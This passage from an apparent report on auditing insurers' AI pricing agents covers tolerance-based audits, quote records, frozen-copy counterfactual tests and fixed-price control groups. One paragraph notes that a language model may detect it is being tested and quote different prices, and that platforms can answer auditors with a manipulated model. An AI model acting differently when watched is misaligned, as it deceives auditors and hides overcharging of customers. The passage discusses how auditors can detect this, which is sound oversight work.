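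They also criticise audits that ask only whether a gap is statistically significant, because a difference of a few pence will be significant if there is enough data, while a small sample may miss a serious one. They propose setting in advance the largest gap that regulators will tolerate and requiring the firm to show that its gap is smaller. The audit can end in a pass, a fail or a finding that there is too little information. With a tolerance of £5, for example, a firm whose penalty probably lies between £1 and £4 would pass, and one with a range of £12 to £20 would fail. A range of −£3 to £11 would mean that the auditor needs more quotes.

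This would suit an audit of loyalty penalties because an insurer with few customers could not pass just by having a sample too small to reveal a problem.

### Questioning the agent itself

Pricing agents are arguably easier to audit than sales staff. Software can record every offer, and an auditor can rerun it on a different customer. An auditor cannot ask a call-centre worker for the same quote 1,000 times or make them forget the previous call. Staff may not know why they offered one caller a discount and refused another, and some insurers had no written pricing strategy.

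That advantage depends on which records the firm keeps. Insurers must currently record how they check for discrimination by tenure, but the FCA's rules on those records do not mention individual quotes or model versions. For an agent, a useful record would contain every offer, including rejected ones, along with the inputs, the conversation, any concessions, the expected cost at the time and the model version. The expected cost is easy to overlook, and some insurers in the FCA's market study had not kept it.

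Besides the version number, the record should include the prompt, the sales history the model was given and how often it updated its prices, because Bichler and colleagues found that prices also depend on how a firm sets up the model. If the agent chooses at random between several prices, the record should also give the probability of each. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops a way to audit pricing algorithms from their data, but the method relies on these probabilities, and the paper leaves open how to do without them.

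Continuous records would also help with frequent updates. Mills recommends that the FCA build AI tools to monitor firms' data almost in real time, while human supervisors keep responsibility for decisions. These tools would need timely, detailed data from firms, but the FCA has been cutting back the insurance pricing data it collects.

Stored quotes show only the prices the agent offered. To find out what it would have offered the same person in different circumstances, an auditor could run altered customer records through a frozen copy of the agent, one that no longer learns. The copy would quote Dan £110 instead of £150 if his record showed frequent log-ins instead of rare ones, but it would still quote £150 if only his tenure were changed, from one year to eight. The auditor would learn that the agent responds to log-ins and not to tenure itself.

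An audit that changes one trait at a time also needs fewer quotes, because it compares each customer with themselves. If the difference between a customer's two quotes has a standard deviation of £10, the auditor can detect an average change of £5 with about 32 customers instead of 1,000 in each group. If the agent's randomness raises that standard deviation to £40, the audit needs about 500 customers.

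The consistency of a model's answers depends partly on who runs it. Tran and Yu tested this with pairs of identical markets, using the same random draws and no forced price cut. The copies gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of cases when Tran and Yu ran the models themselves, but in only 23% to 45% when they used models through OpenAI's online service. The disagreement added noise but did not bias the results. A firm that rents its model may also lose access to an old version when the supplier withdraws it.

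An auditor who changes one trait at a time can miss a penalty that depends on several. Suppose an agent charges £150 to anyone who shows at least two of three signs of inertia: rare log-ins, automatic renewal and no visits to a comparison website. If a customer shows all three, changing any one of them leaves the price at £150, so each test finds no effect. The auditor has to change two at once, and with 20 traits there are 190 pairs to try. Testing many traits also produces false alarms. At 5% significance, an auditor who tests 20 traits that have no effect on the price should expect one of them to appear to have an effect.

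Conversations are harder to replay because the customer's stored reply no longer fits if the frozen copy opens with a different offer. The auditor then has to simulate a new reply. If the simulated customer haggles more readily than a real one, the agent's prices would look lower than those real customers get.

A language model may also detect that it is being tested and quote prices it would not quote to real customers. Firms could cheat deliberately, too. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies a platform that recognises an auditor's queries and answers them with a manipulated model. To detect this, the auditor needs some independent idea of what honest answers would look like. Renewal letters collected from an insurer's customers would provide one. If the copy quotes £110 for people whose letters show £150, the test is not capturing the prices real customers get.

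### A control group with fixed prices

An auditor testing a frozen copy of the agent has to guess which customer traits to change. A control group would avoid this. An insurer could charge a random 5% of its customers the expected cost of insuring them plus a fixed £10, and record what the agent would have charged them. The auditor would then check whether customers the agent would have charged a higher margin were also more likely to renew at the fixed £10 margin.

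In the example, everyone in the control group pays £110. The renewal rate is 95% among customers the agent would have charged £150 and 80% among those it would have charged £110. The agent would therefore charge more to people who are less likely to leave, and the auditor can establish this without knowing how the agent identifies them. About 75 customers of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. The test works whether the agent identifies inert customers at the first quote or only later.

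The result would not prove why the agent chose those prices. Customers who prefer the phone might both cost more to serve and renew more often, so the insurer should have a chance to explain the prices. The auditor would also have to hide from the agent which customers were in the control group, because the agent could otherwise record harmless prices for them.

A control group costs the insurer money. In the example, the agent earns an average of £26 per customer, while a fixed price of £110 earns £8.75. Charging 5% of customers the fixed price would reduce total profit by about 3%, and all of that loss would come from customers the agent would have charged £150. A higher fixed price would cost the insurer less but would overcharge active customers in the control group, only 20% of whom would renew at £130. Small insurers might need several years to collect enough renewals, and the agent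 would have changed by then.

The control group also cannot show whether prices are too high for everyone. An agent that charged all customers £150 would pass, because it would not set a higher margin for inert customers than for active ones. A regulator needs to know the seller's costs to detect this. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* found in experiments that a regulator who knew very little about a seller's costs could fail to detect prices above the competitive level.
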